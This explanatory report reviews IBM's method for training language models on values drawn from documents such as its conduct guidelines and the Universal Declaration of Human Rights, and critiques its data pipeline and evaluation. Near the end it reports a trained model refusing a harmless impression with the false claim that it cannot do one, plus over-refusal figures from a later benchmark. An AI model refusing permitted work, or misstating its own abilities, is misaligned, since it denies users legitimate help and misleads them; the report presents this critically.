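# Value Alignment from Unstructured Text: IBM's Method for Training Language Models on the Values in a Document

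## The problem: values written in documents rather than in rules or labels

A large language model learns to write fluently by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. This does not determine how the model should behave, so developers train it further, a process called alignment. Value alignment trains a model to act in line with a particular set of values, such as those of a person, a company or a country. Alignment needs data, usually examples of good answers or comparisons of better and worse ones. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to produce such data automatically from an ordinary document, such as a company's conduct policy. A large model writes questions and answers from each passage, and a smaller model trains on them.

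Inkit Padhi, Pierre Dognin, Manish Nagireddy, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, Prasanna Sattigeri and Kush R. Varshney, all of IBM Research, released the paper in August 2024. In November they published it in the industry track of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, held that year in Miami. They also presented it as a poster at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in a workshop on pluralistic alignment, the study of how models can serve people whose values differ.

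### Labels and principles

In 2024 developers had two usual sources of alignment data. One was human preference labels, for which a labeller compares two answers to a question and marks one as accepted and the other as rejected. Training then pushes the model towards answers like the accepted ones. Padhi and colleagues object that such labels take a lot of time and money. They add that a model trained on them can overfit to the preferences of the majority, a point they take from earlier research and do not test.

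The other source was a short list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written rules. The complaint about this approach is that someone must first distil the principles by hand. Anthropic drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Padhi and colleagues say that getting from the Declaration to the model took expensive curation, followed by rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour).

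Padhi and colleagues start from the premise that most organisations have already written down their values in prose meant for people. They give no figures for this, though every employer with a conduct code is an example. If a model could learn directly from that prose, a developer could quickly adapt the model to a new value system. The researchers call their result a baseline, which developers could then improve with human preferences.

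Three techniques recur in this report. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given questions. Preference data adds a rejected answer to each question, so the model also gets examples of what to avoid. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. When a user asks a question, software finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt.

RAG is the obvious alternative, since a company could give the model the relevant page of its policy. Padhi and colleagues reply that they want the values in a text to shape the model's responses, beyond grounding its answers in that text. An employee who asks how to divide the week between a job and a volunteer software project may not know that a policy applies.

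### Two documents

The main test document is IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines*, 46 pages that IBM's employees must follow. *Alignment Studio*, an earlier IBM paper (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), reports that the guidelines contain about 11,500 words and 306 separate policies that the company could enforce. The document mixes plain rules with boxes headed "Watch out!" or "Did you know?" and with questions and answers, such as whether an employee may talk to competitors at all (yes, at a trade association meeting, for example).

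An explicit value is one that the document states outright. In section 4.1, for example, IBM tells employees to "never make misleading or dishonest statements to anyone". An implicit value is one that the document conveys without stating it, often by describing a situation. In section 7.4, an employee sits on the board of a civic organisation that must decide whether to buy IBM products. IBM advises the employee to disclose the connection and consider abstaining. IBM doesn't write in the passage that people should not use a position of trust to favour their employer, but a reader will probably infer it.

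The line between the two kinds of value is not sharp. The advice to disclose is explicit, and only the reason for it is left unsaid. Padhi and colleagues give no test for telling the two kinds apart and do not score them separately. They note only that the Guidelines convey values either directly or through "story-like decision-making scenarios". Much of this material is only loosely story-like. In section 7.3, on insider trading, the scenario is one sentence about an employee who knows that IBM is considering a deal with a business partner and must not trade that company's shares until the news is public.

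The second document is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Its 30 short articles cover civil, social, cultural and economic rights, including freedom of thought and religion. It is an odd example of unstructured text because most articles state a right explicitly, which makes the Declaration close to a list of principles. It tests whether the method works on a very different subject, but it is a weak test of whether a model can learn values that a text only implies.

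### Alignment Studio

All six authors had already worked on Alignment Studio, which a team of 19 at IBM released in March 2024 and later published in the journal *IEEE Internet Computing*. Alignment Studio is a design for tools that a company could use to train a model on its own regulations, a term the team uses to include laws, industry standards and house rules. Achintalwar and colleagues compare the design to a thermostat system, in which somebody sets a temperature, a controller runs the furnace, and a sensor measures how far the room is from the target. The design's three components are called Framers, Instructors and Auditors.

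Framers produces the training data. The team argued that training on the raw text of the Guidelines would teach a model the vocabulary but give it too little signal to learn the policies. So they prepared seed examples from the document: topics with their paragraphs, questions with their answers, and call-out boxes. These covered only summarising and answering questions, so the team prompted other language models to write more varied examples. That yielded about 100,000 examples, of which about 76,000 remained for training after the team filtered out malformed ones and held some back for testing.

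People also wrote short scenarios for a few policies. In one, an employee called Asha declines to tell a good friend about a confidential deal. Some scenarios comply with the policy, some break it, and others are ambiguous because the facts given don't show whether it was followed. Language models could then generate more scenarios from these to cover every policy in the document.

The team admitted that they could not be sure machine-written examples would cover all of the Guidelines. Their remedy was an ontology, a structured map of entities and the relations between them, built partly from the open database Wikidata. For example, a rule that employees may not work for a competitor is of little use to a model without information on who the competitors are, which the ontology can supply. Developers can also check that every term and relation in the map appears in the training data at least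 once.

The Instructors component trains the model by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. Since a regulatory document may contain conflicting values, developers can train a separate scoring model for each value and let users set the relative weights. The weights can also come from the context of use. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), by Pierre Dognin and colleagues, addresses that problem with a system that combines text from several models trained independently for different contexts. Its example of a conflict is between efficiency and employees' well-being.

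Auditors test the aligned model, first on a small curated set of cases and then by human red-teaming. Red-teamers write prompts that probe a policy and grade the responses of both the aligned model and an unaligned one. If only the aligned model follows the policy, the training was needed. If both follow it, the case was too easy. If both fail, the developers need more or better data. If the unaligned model does better, conflicting values or poor data may have done harm. Achintalwar and colleagues insist that this work must continue as long as people are using the model.

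The team demonstrated the design on a model from IBM's own Granite family, giving RAG to both the aligned and unaligned versions for a fair comparison. In one prompt, an imagined employee asks what inside information about IBM's new venture fund they may send to their brother, who runs an AI start-up. The unaligned model recited a definition of inside information, while the aligned model began with "None" and explained the prohibition. The example is a persuasive illustration but thin evidence, because the team showed three prompts and published no scores. They also trained the model by SFT alone, so they did not test the weighting of conflicting values.

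The August paper kept the central idea that a language model can write the training data, but it used no human seed examples. Padhi and colleagues describe the process as fully automatic, though they wrote the prompt templates by hand, and someone picks a keyword such as "rights" or "policies" for each new document. Automation let them move from a corporate code to a human rights declaration with almost no extra work. They also ran a numerical comparison with other methods, which Alignment Studio lacks.

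Padhi and colleagues dropped several parts of the Alignment Studio approach. Their method has no ontology, so nothing checks that the questions cover the document, which is the gap the Alignment Studio team had worried about. It also does not weight values, so when two passages conflict, both feed the training data without anyone resolving the conflict. Automatic scores and a judge model replace the human auditors because the researchers found human studies infeasible. The method also omits ambiguous scenarios. The earlier team wanted a model to indicate when it lacked the information to answer, but the later preference data pairs each question with one faithful and one unfaithful answer and has no category for cases that the document leaves open.

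### Who sets the values

Both papers are based on a view about who should decide how a model behaves. Companies that build large models usually align them against harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as hate speech. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that no common list of harms can be complete, and that parts of it will be wrong in some settings. A medical application should not treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a bank may want its chatbot not to discuss competitors. Their examples even include China's legal requirement that generated content reflect core socialist values. They write that they may not agree with every example themselves, which illustrates their point that their personal values are not universal and that they should not impose them on the people who use the model.

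Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that a provider that builds its own ethics into a closed model, and lets nobody change them, treats other people's morality much as colonial powers did. Varshney therefore wants models open enough for application developers to tune, with values that come from the communities where the model will work. Those communities should be able to afford the tuning, and it should accept values in forms other than commandments. Varshney's main example is Hindu tradition, which teaches right conduct mostly through the stories in its epics and lore. This helps explain IBM's interest in implicit values. A conduct policy that includes a few short scenarios also conveys values through stories, to a small extent.

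The choice of test documents fits poorly with this. Varshney names the Universal Declaration as an example of moral universalism, which is itself open to the charge of coloniality, yet it is one of the two documents used in the paper Varshney co-wrote. IBM wrote the other document, the Guidelines, for its staff, so a model trained on them takes on the employer's values, which the employees who use it may not share. The method gives control to whoever supplies the document, and that need not be a community.

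The method would work as well on a bad document as on a good one. Varshney addresses a version of this worry, that models with few fixed controls are dangerous, partly by citing an argument that open models add negligible risk. That argument dates from 2023 and concerned the much weaker models of the time. Varshney also answers that such objections are paternalistic, which will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is real.

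### IBM's work since 2024

Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, sort alignment by its audience, from a single user to all of humanity. They count alignment from unstructured text as "public" alignment, meaning alignment to a community. They also separate conduct that applies everywhere, such as not stealing, from conduct tied to a context, such as following a company rule that a manager must approve air travel in advance. For context-bound conduct they recommend adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can switch in when needed. Padhi and colleagues had instead retrained all of their model's weights, which Varshney had judged too costly for most application developers.

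The newest work moves back towards structure and human review. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), again including Varshney, criticise the 2024 method because its policies are "not directly verifiable by relevant stakeholders". A company lawyer, for example, cannot easily check what a model has drawn from 46 pages of prose. They argue that free-form policies lead to ambiguous readings that nobody can reliably enforce or test, which comes close to rejecting the 2024 premise. In their system, each policy is a short structured file that lists what a reply may and may not contain. Software then generates prompts designed to break the policy, together with safe replies, as training data.

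Six IBM participants with legal, security and AI backgrounds tried the format on 102 draft policies. Five of them debated the drafts, and the sixth, who had real authority in the company, decided which to approve. The set shrank to 80, largely because the participants merged duplicates. Baracaldo and colleagues report that they trained adapters successfully on data from the resulting policies, but they give no scores.

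In an undated post on how it builds its Granite models, IBM likewise describes how its researchers turn about 80 policies, drafted with its data governance experts, into synthetic questions and answers. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says in the post that synthetic data works well when examples need to vary only slightly, but that more diverse examples require a human.

Ordinary documents still play a part in the process. During the trial, the legal experts often supported their proposed changes with documents, and Baracaldo and colleagues concluded that software could draft the policy files for experts to review.

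## How a document becomes training data and then a trained model

Software first cuts the document into short passages, called chunks. Padhi and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as the teacher, the larger model that writes the training data, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the student, the smaller model that trains on it. The student has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Both are open models from the French company Mistral AI and could already follow instructions and hold a conversation.

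### Cutting the document into chunks

An automatic parser produced 78 chunks from the Guidelines and 38 from the Declaration. Achintalwar and colleagues had counted 78 paragraphs in the Guidelines, so a chunk is probably one paragraph. The average Guidelines chunk has about 150 words and contains about four of the document's 306 policies. The Declaration's chunks are around 50 words each.

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), for example, might form a single chunk. The 38-word article forbids "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" and attacks on anyone's honour and reputation, and gives everyone a right to legal protection against both.

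From here on, the teacher works from one chunk at a time. This ties each example to a specific piece of text, but it loses any value that the document spreads over several passages, because no later step combines them. Suppose a question asks whether police with a court order may open a kidnapping suspect's post. A good answer needs Article 29, which allows the law to limit all the rights in the Declaration to protect other people's rights and to meet the needs of morality, public order and the general welfare. A teacher working from Article 12 has only the word "arbitrary" to suggest that some interference is acceptable.

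### Instruction data

Instruction data consists of questions with one answer each. Padhi and colleagues prompt the teacher for a set of diverse questions about the passage. The questions must be clear, grammatical, consistent with the passage and not generic-sounding. The teacher returns them without answers, in a format that software can read. The prompt template has slots for the passage, the number of questions and a keyword, which is "policies" for the Guidelines and "rights" for the Declaration. It ends with a request for questions about situations that test the policies or rights "either implied or explicitly mentioned" in the passage.

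Those five words, which also appear in the preference prompt, are the only part of the method that targets implicit values. No step identifies the reason behind a story or checks that a question reflects it. The phrase is also missing from the prompt for answers, which tells the teacher to answer from the passage "and no prior knowledge". In the example of the employee on a civic board, the teacher might write a question about misusing a position of trust, but an answer that kept strictly to the passage would only repeat the advice to disclose the connection and consider abstaining.

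The teacher writes five questions per call. Generating more per call would save money by reducing the number of calls, but Padhi and colleagues warn that too high a number leads to hallucinated and malformed output. A hallucinated question might be how many days a victim has to file a complaint under Article 12, which sets no deadline. The answer prompt has no instructions for such a case, so the teacher may invent a deadline.

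The teacher generates questions with nucleus sampling, which picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a group of likely ones, so repeated calls give different questions. It generates answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, to keep the answer close to the passage.

Padhi and colleagues published no training examples from the Declaration, so the ones here are made up. The teacher might generate a question from Article 12 about whether a landlord violated a tenant's rights by opening her letters to find out if she could afford the rent. A second call, containing the passage and this question, might produce the answer that he did, because nobody may interfere arbitrarily with another person's correspondence, and that the law should protect her.

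Greedy decoding reduces random errors but doesn't correct a consistent misreading. If the teacher took "arbitrary" to mean only "illegal", it would conclude that any search allowed by a statute respects Article 12, and this mistake could recur unnoticed in hundreds of answers. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge doesn't prevent this either, because interpreting the word requires some prior knowledge.

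The finished example contains the question and the answer but not the passage, so the student has to learn the content of Article 12 well enough to answer without it. Padhi and colleagues wrote all their data as questions and answers because that format seemed to work well for alignment. However, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later found in *Teaching Claude Why* that documents taught a model Anthropic's constitution better than chat data did.

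### Preference data

For preference data, the teacher first judges whether each chunk contains information about values, and the pipeline drops those that don't. The instruction data has no such filter. Padhi and colleagues filter the preference data because poor examples are especially damaging in preference training, but they don't report how many chunks they dropped. The teacher may overlook values that a passage only implies, and so discard the kind of material that sets this method apart from training on a list of principles.

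For each remaining chunk, the teacher writes five questions in response to a single prompt, each with a faithful and an unfaithful answer. The prompt requires the unfaithful answer to be incorrect and contradict the passage. In the instruction pipeline, by contrast, every answer gets its own call. Software then labels the answers "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether the prompt requested a faithful or an unfaithful one. Nobody checks that the teacher followed the prompt, so if a supposedly faithful answer is wrong, the student trains towards the mistake.

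Padhi and colleagues show three questions from the part of this data they held back for testing. One is about what to do when a colleague keeps reporting incomplete hours on a client project. Another is about whether an IBM employee who learns of a possible acquisition may buy the target company's shares before the announcement. The last is about work permits for a business trip abroad. These are practical questions that an employee might ask, though the one about shares has an obvious answer.

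An invented question based on Article 12 might describe a police officer who wants to read a journalist's letters because the journalist has criticised the mayor. The faithful answer is that the officer must not, since this would be arbitrary interference with correspondence. A useful unfaithful answer would be that the officer may read the letters provided that their contents stay confidential. This sounds responsible, but reading the letters would violate the journalist's privacy even if the officer told no one what they said. An answer that the police can read anyone's letters whenever they like would be less useful, because a model could reject it without having learned anything from Article 12.

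A teacher model asked to write wrong answers will probably produce many that are easy to spot. Padhi and colleagues admit that even a strong teacher struggled to write good, varied preference data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAlign*, warn that a single model writing examples directly often gives "overly simple or superficial cases", and they collect rejected answers from actual violations instead.

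Easy rejected answers may matter less than this suggests. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the training method IBM used. Varying the quality of the rejected answers barely changed the results when the accepted answers stayed fixed, but better accepted answers consistently helped. Their mathematical explanation is that DPO favours answers more common among the accepted examples than among the rejected ones. Changing the rejected examples therefore has little effect if the changes involve only answers that would hardly ever appear among the accepted ones.

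On this evidence, the accepted answers are the bigger worry, since they can be only as good as Mixtral's reading of the passage. But Pan and colleagues measured the general quality of answers, whereas following a conduct policy often depends on a fine distinction, such as what an employee may tell a relative about a deal. A student model may need to see plausible mistakes to learn such distinctions.

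### How much data, and how much repetition

Padhi and colleagues removed malformed and duplicate items, which left the following totals. They then set some of these items aside for validation and testing. The rates per chunk are the totals divided by the number of chunks. For preference data, these rates are minimums because the filter had removed some chunks.

| Document | Chunks | Instruction samples | Per chunk | Preference samples | Per chunk |
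|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 78 | 123,000 | about 1,580 | 164,000 | at least 2,100 |
| Declaration | 38 | 64,000 | about 1,680 | 76,000 | at least 2,000 |

At the average rate, Article 12 would yield about 1,680 instruction questions, or 44 for every word. At five questions per call, that takes more than 330 calls with the same prompt. The prompt doesn't include the questions from earlier calls, so nothing steers the teacher away from repeating similar stories about opened letters. The filter removes duplicates, but Padhi and colleagues describe it only as basic. If it removes only exact copies, it would keep both a story about a landlord who opens a tenant's letters and one about an employer who opens a worker's letters.

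Some of this repetition is useful, because a student trained on one rule in many settings is more likely to apply it in a new one. But the 123,000 samples contain far less information than 123,000 independent samples would, because the teacher generated them all from a text of 11,500 words.

The similar rates for the two documents also suggest that the researchers ran about the same number of calls on every chunk. If so, a paragraph with eight policies gets about as many questions as a paragraph with one, and the Declaration's ban on slavery gets about as many as its right to paid holidays. The amount of practice the student gets on each value would then depend on how the parser divides the document.

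### Supervised fine-tuning

The student trains first on the instruction data, by SFT. The aim is to find the parameters that make the teacher's answers as probable as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{sft}} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{|D_{\text{sft}}|} -\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, and $D_{\text{sft}}$ is the instruction data, with $|D_{\text{sft}}|$ examples. In example $i$, $x_i$ is the question and $y_i$ is the teacher's answer. The term $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ gives exactly that answer to that question. "Argmin" means the $\theta$ that makes the sum smallest, and $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the student with those parameters.

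The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a low loss. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so taking the logarithm makes the loss a sum over tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. In the landlord example, training gradually raises the probability that the student gives to each word of the teacher's answer, given the words before it.

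Padhi and colleagues trained for up to five epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and they raised it gradually over the first tenth of training. With some 1,600 questions per chunk, five passes mean that the student could train on a single paragraph about 8,000 times. It would also train repeatedly on any error that the teacher repeats.

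### Direct Preference Optimization

The student then trains on the preference data, by DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers. DPO works directly on pairs of answers:

$$\pi_{\text{pref}} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{|D_{\text{pref}}|} -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_i(y_{iw}) - g_i(y_{il})\,]\big)$$

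$D_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference data, $x_i$ is again a question, $y_{iw}$ is the accepted answer (w for "winning") and $y_{il}$ is the rejected one (l for "losing"). Training updates $\pi_\theta$, which starts as a copy of the previous stage's model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, while the original stays frozen as a reference. For any answer $y$ to question $x_i$, the quantity $g_i(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x_i)$ compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the reference. It is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The final model is $\pi_{\text{pref}}$.

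At the start the student and the reference are identical, so $g_i$ is 0 for both answers. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss for each pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the accepted answer about the journalist's letters and halves that of the rejected one. Padhi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.139. As a result, $\sigma$ rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

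That is a small drop in loss for what looks like a big change, but an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token compound. Suppose both answers have 50 tokens. If each token of the accepted answer becomes 25% more likely, and each token of the rejected answer becomes less likely by the same factor, the loss falls to about 0.10.

Each training step raises the probability of the accepted answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push for pairs that the student still ranks wrongly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. When they tried a simpler method without it on summarising forum posts, the model just repeated the word "when". A higher value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it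 can fall even if the accepted answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

In the standard recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people choose between them, so the rejected answers are mistakes the model makes. In IBM's version, the teacher writes both. The SFT stage partly makes up for this by training the student to write like the teacher. But the teacher wrote the rejected answers to be wrong, and the student may never have been likely to give them.

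The learning rate for DPO was 1e-8, a hundred times lower than both the SFT rate and the default that Rafailov and colleagues used with the same $\beta$. Padhi and colleagues don't explain the choice. They also used larger batches for DPO, with 256 pairs per processor for each update compared with 16 examples in SFT, so a pass through the data involved far fewer updates. Common optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, move each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every update. If the optimiser here behaved this way, one pass of DPO on the Guidelines could move a parameter only about a thousandth as far as one pass of SFT.

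## What the two experiments measured and what they show

Padhi and colleagues compared five versions of the student on each document. The first two were the student after SFT and the student after both SFT and DPO, with no text from the document in the prompt. The next two were the same models with RAG, which added the single best-matching chunk to the prompt. The fifth was a raw-text fine-tuning baseline, also with RAG. It was trained by next-word prediction on the document's own text, without any questions or answers.

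The test questions came from synthetic data the researchers had held back, about 12,000 samples for the Guidelines and 6,000 for the Declaration.

### How the researchers scored the answers

Three automatic metrics compare a model's answer with a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE also counts shared words and phrases, but gives more weight to how much of the reference the answer covers. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, warn that such metrics can give a good answer a low score because its wording differs. Suppose the reference says that an employee may not buy some shares because this would be insider trading. A model that answers "Wait until the deal is public" is right, but would get a BLEU score near zero.

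The fourth measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is Prometheus-2, an open model that Kim and colleagues built to evaluate other models. IBM gave it a rubric based on faithfulness and relevance to the value in the passage. On three sets of human judgements, excluding ties, Prometheus-2 agreed with people 72% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those sets cover general chat and harmlessness, not company policies, and Kim and colleagues advise against relying on a model judge alone.

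| Version of the student | RAG | Guidelines: BLEU | Guidelines: win rate | Declaration: BLEU | Declaration: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-text fine-tuning | yes | 26.1 | 0.524 | 22.9 | 0.497 |
| SFT | yes | 32.7 | 0.389 | 31.3 | 0.492 |
| SFT plus DPO | yes | 32.7 | 0.390 | 31.2 | 0.478 |
| SFT | no | 36.7 | 0.603 | 35.6 | 0.649 |
| SFT plus DPO | no | 38.5 | 0.615 | 35.7 | 0.640 |

### Did DPO help?

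Padhi and colleagues write that the DPO model without RAG beats every other method on every metric. This is true for the Guidelines, but on the Declaration the DPO model ties with the SFT model on BERTScore, and it loses on win rate.

The win rates in the table are also hard to interpret. Each is an average over the four other versions, and the judge always saw the named model's answer first. Judges of this kind often favour an answer because of its position. The researchers published the result of every pairing in both orders, so averaging the two orders can correct for this. On the Guidelines, the judge preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 53.9% of the time when the DPO answer came first. When the SFT answer came first, the judge preferred it 49.9% of the time, which leaves 50.1% for DPO. DPO's average is therefore 52.0%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

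| Opponent of the DPO model | Document | DPO answer first | DPO answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Guidelines | 53.9% | 100 − 49.9 = 50.1% | 52.0% |
| SFT | Declaration | 52.9% | 100 − 55.9 = 44.1% | 48.5% |
| Raw text with RAG | Guidelines | 59.0% | 100 − 44.7 = 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Raw text with RAG | Declaration | 70.9% | 100 − 45.5 = 54.5% | 62.7% |

The effect of answer order, which Padhi and colleagues call minor, is 16 percentage points in the last row. Across all the pairings on the Declaration, the judge chose the first answer 55% of the time. That bias is bigger than the difference between SFT and DPO on either document.

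DPO raised the win rate by two points on one document and lowered it by one and a half on the other. The 12,000 questions all come from a few dozen passages, so the standard error of a win rate is probably larger than the roughly half a point expected from independent questions. The researchers also report no repeat training runs, and a second run could easily reverse the order of the two models.

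The published error figures don't settle the matter, because they match the spread of each model's win rates against its four opponents rather than a margin of error. The DPO model's win rate on the Guidelines, for example, is given as 0.615 ± 0.06, and its four win rates range from 0.539 to 0.666. This spread reflects how much the opponents differ in strength, and testing more questions would not shrink it.

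The DPO stage may have had so little effect because its learning rate was very low. This is an inference, but the rows with RAG support it. In those rows, the SFT and DPO models have almost the same BLEU scores on both documents, and they split their head-to-head comparisons on the Guidelines evenly. If the training barely changed the model, we can't judge from this experiment whether the preference data was any good.

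Nearly all the improvement over the baseline therefore comes from SFT. The SFT model without RAG beats the baseline about 57% of the time on the Guidelines and 63% on the Declaration, after the same correction for order. The lead is real but modest, since the judge still preferred the baseline's answer in about two in five comparisons.

### Learning the values or learning the teacher's style

The SFT model's lead over the baseline is larger in BLEU, but it is weaker evidence. Mixtral apparently wrote both the reference answers and the training answers, since both come from the same synthetic data, and only the SFT model trained on Mixtral's answers. It could raise its BLEU score by picking up Mixtral's common phrases and typical answer length, without learning the policy any better.

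The judge has a similar problem, because Kim and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Mixtral. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges tend to favour students trained on data from a related model. In one experiment they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Gemini 1.5, and had both teachers judge the results. On average, a student's win rate from its own teacher was 23.6% above the mean of its win rates from the two teachers. A student with a mean of 50% would therefore get about 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other. The effect almost vanished when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Li and colleagues say the risk also exists when the judge was fine-tuned from the model that generated the data, as in IBM's case.

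One of IBM's results suggests that the bias was not overwhelming. When both models had RAG, the judge preferred the raw-text baseline to the SFT model about 60% of the time on the Guidelines. A judge that only favored Mixtral's style should have preferred the SFT model. BLEU ranks the SFT model higher, at 32.7 compared with 26.1 for the baseline. Resolving this disagreement requires someone to read the answers, but the researchers used no human raters.

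The test questions may also be too similar to the training questions. Padhi and colleagues describe splitting the data by sample, not by chunk, so questions from the same chunk can appear in both sets. With so many questions per chunk, a test question about an employee who hears of a merger probably has several near-copies in the training set. A good score would then show that the model has learned its training examples. Holding back entire chunks would test whether it had absorbed broader values from the rest of the document, and using questions from real employees would test whether it could help them.

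### Why did retrieval make the models worse?

RAG made the SFT model worse, although the researchers expected it to help. Adding a passage cut the model's BLEU score by about four points on both documents. In direct comparisons, averaged over both presentation orders, the judge preferred the SFT model without the passage 68% of the time on the Guidelines and 63% on the Declaration. The decline persisted even with perfect retrieval, so bad search results can't explain it.

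Padhi and colleagues suggest a conflict between the knowledge stored in the model and the knowledge supplied in the prompt. Other researchers have documented such conflicts, but one is odd here because the teacher wrote the training answers from these same passages, so the two sources should mostly agree.

A simpler explanation is that the student's training prompts never included a passage, so it became worse at using one. Padhi and colleagues could have tested this by including the passage in some training prompts, but they left the question for later work.

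Training on a document and retrieving from it can work well together. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in each text and then write about how pairs and triplets of them relate. This turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of training text, on which they trained Llama 3 8B. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the originals:

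| Model | Without RAG | With RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval raised the trained model's accuracy by more than six points. Unlike IBM, they tested knowledge of stories and articles rather than values, and they trained on continuous prose mixed with general web text, which may have preserved the model's ability to use a passage. Their result shows that a drop is avoidable, but it doesn't prove that the question-and-answer format caused the drop in IBM's experiment.

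Their table also includes a comparison that IBM's lacks, in which the untrained model with RAG beat the trained model without it, 60.4% to 56.2%. Padhi and colleagues present RAG as a rival method, assuming that any capable model should do well when it has the relevant values in its prompt. But they never report a score for the original Mistral model with the relevant passage, or the entire document, in its prompt. A company choosing between training a model and pasting its policy into the prompt would want that score most.

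The raw-text model is a poor baseline because Yang and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on the raw articles left it worse at the questions than no training at all. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage a model's general command of English, and that a text that states each fact only once or twice gives the model too little variety to learn from. If the same thing happened to Mistral, IBM's method outperformed a model that training had made worse. The Llama 3 result does support IBM's decision to generate new text from a document instead of training on the document directly.

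### The sample answers

Padhi and colleagues also published some of the models' answers, including the SFT and DPO models' answers to the three test questions on the Guidelines, about incomplete hours, share buying and work permits. On the hours, both models advise telling a manager and IBM's lawyers. On the shares, both answer no, and the DPO model adds a definition of inside information and a warning about fines and jail. On the permits, the SFT model gives a long, repetitive answer, while the DPO model briefly refers the employee to IBM's immigration team.

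This is sensible advice, and some of it is specific to IBM. But the researchers don't show what the untrained model would have said, so it is unclear how much of the advice came from the training.

For the Declaration, the researchers did show the untrained model's responses, using three "cherry-picked" prompts, as they describe them, from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the most convincing example, a user asks for insults for someone from Russia. The untrained model lists seven after some disclaimers, while the trained model refuses and cites equality and non-discrimination. In another, a user asks for pranks to play on someone in the bathroom. The untrained model suggests eight, including a fake spider, while the trained model declines, citing respect for privacy, which some readers will find a little too strict.

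The last prompt asks for an impression of Donald Trump. The untrained model does one, but the trained model replies that it doesn't have "the ability to do impressions", which is false, since it could do one before the training. Nothing in the Declaration forbids impressions of politicians, and Article 19 protects freedom of expression. This needless refusal is surprising because the researchers chose the three examples to illustrate their method's benefits. They didn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, or whether the training damaged its general abilities, such as mathematics or coding.

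### Testing what a model does

IBM's published questions about the Guidelines ask what an employee should do. A model could answer all of them correctly and still help an employee break the rules, for example by drafting an email that tips off a relative about a deal. Later benchmarks test more directly whether a model would give such help.

In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, each with lists of what its chatbot may do and must not do. A car maker's chatbot, for example, may explain crash-test ratings but must not discuss competitors. The researchers put each organisation's policies in its chatbot's instructions and generated 5,920 requests, some plain and some borderline or disguised. Their judge model agreed with human raters on 95% of responses.

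The seven main models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, handled at least 97% of the plain permitted requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of the plain forbidden ones. The disguised requests were harder still, and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, refused 3% of them. A model could fail in this way and still get excellent scores on IBM's kind of test.

Testing a model on both lists also shows whether it is too cautious. When Choi and colleagues placed a filter in front of GPT-5, the system correctly refused 97% of the plain forbidden requests, but its score on borderline permitted requests fell from 97% to 37%. A test like this would have shown whether the refusal to do the impression was a fluke.

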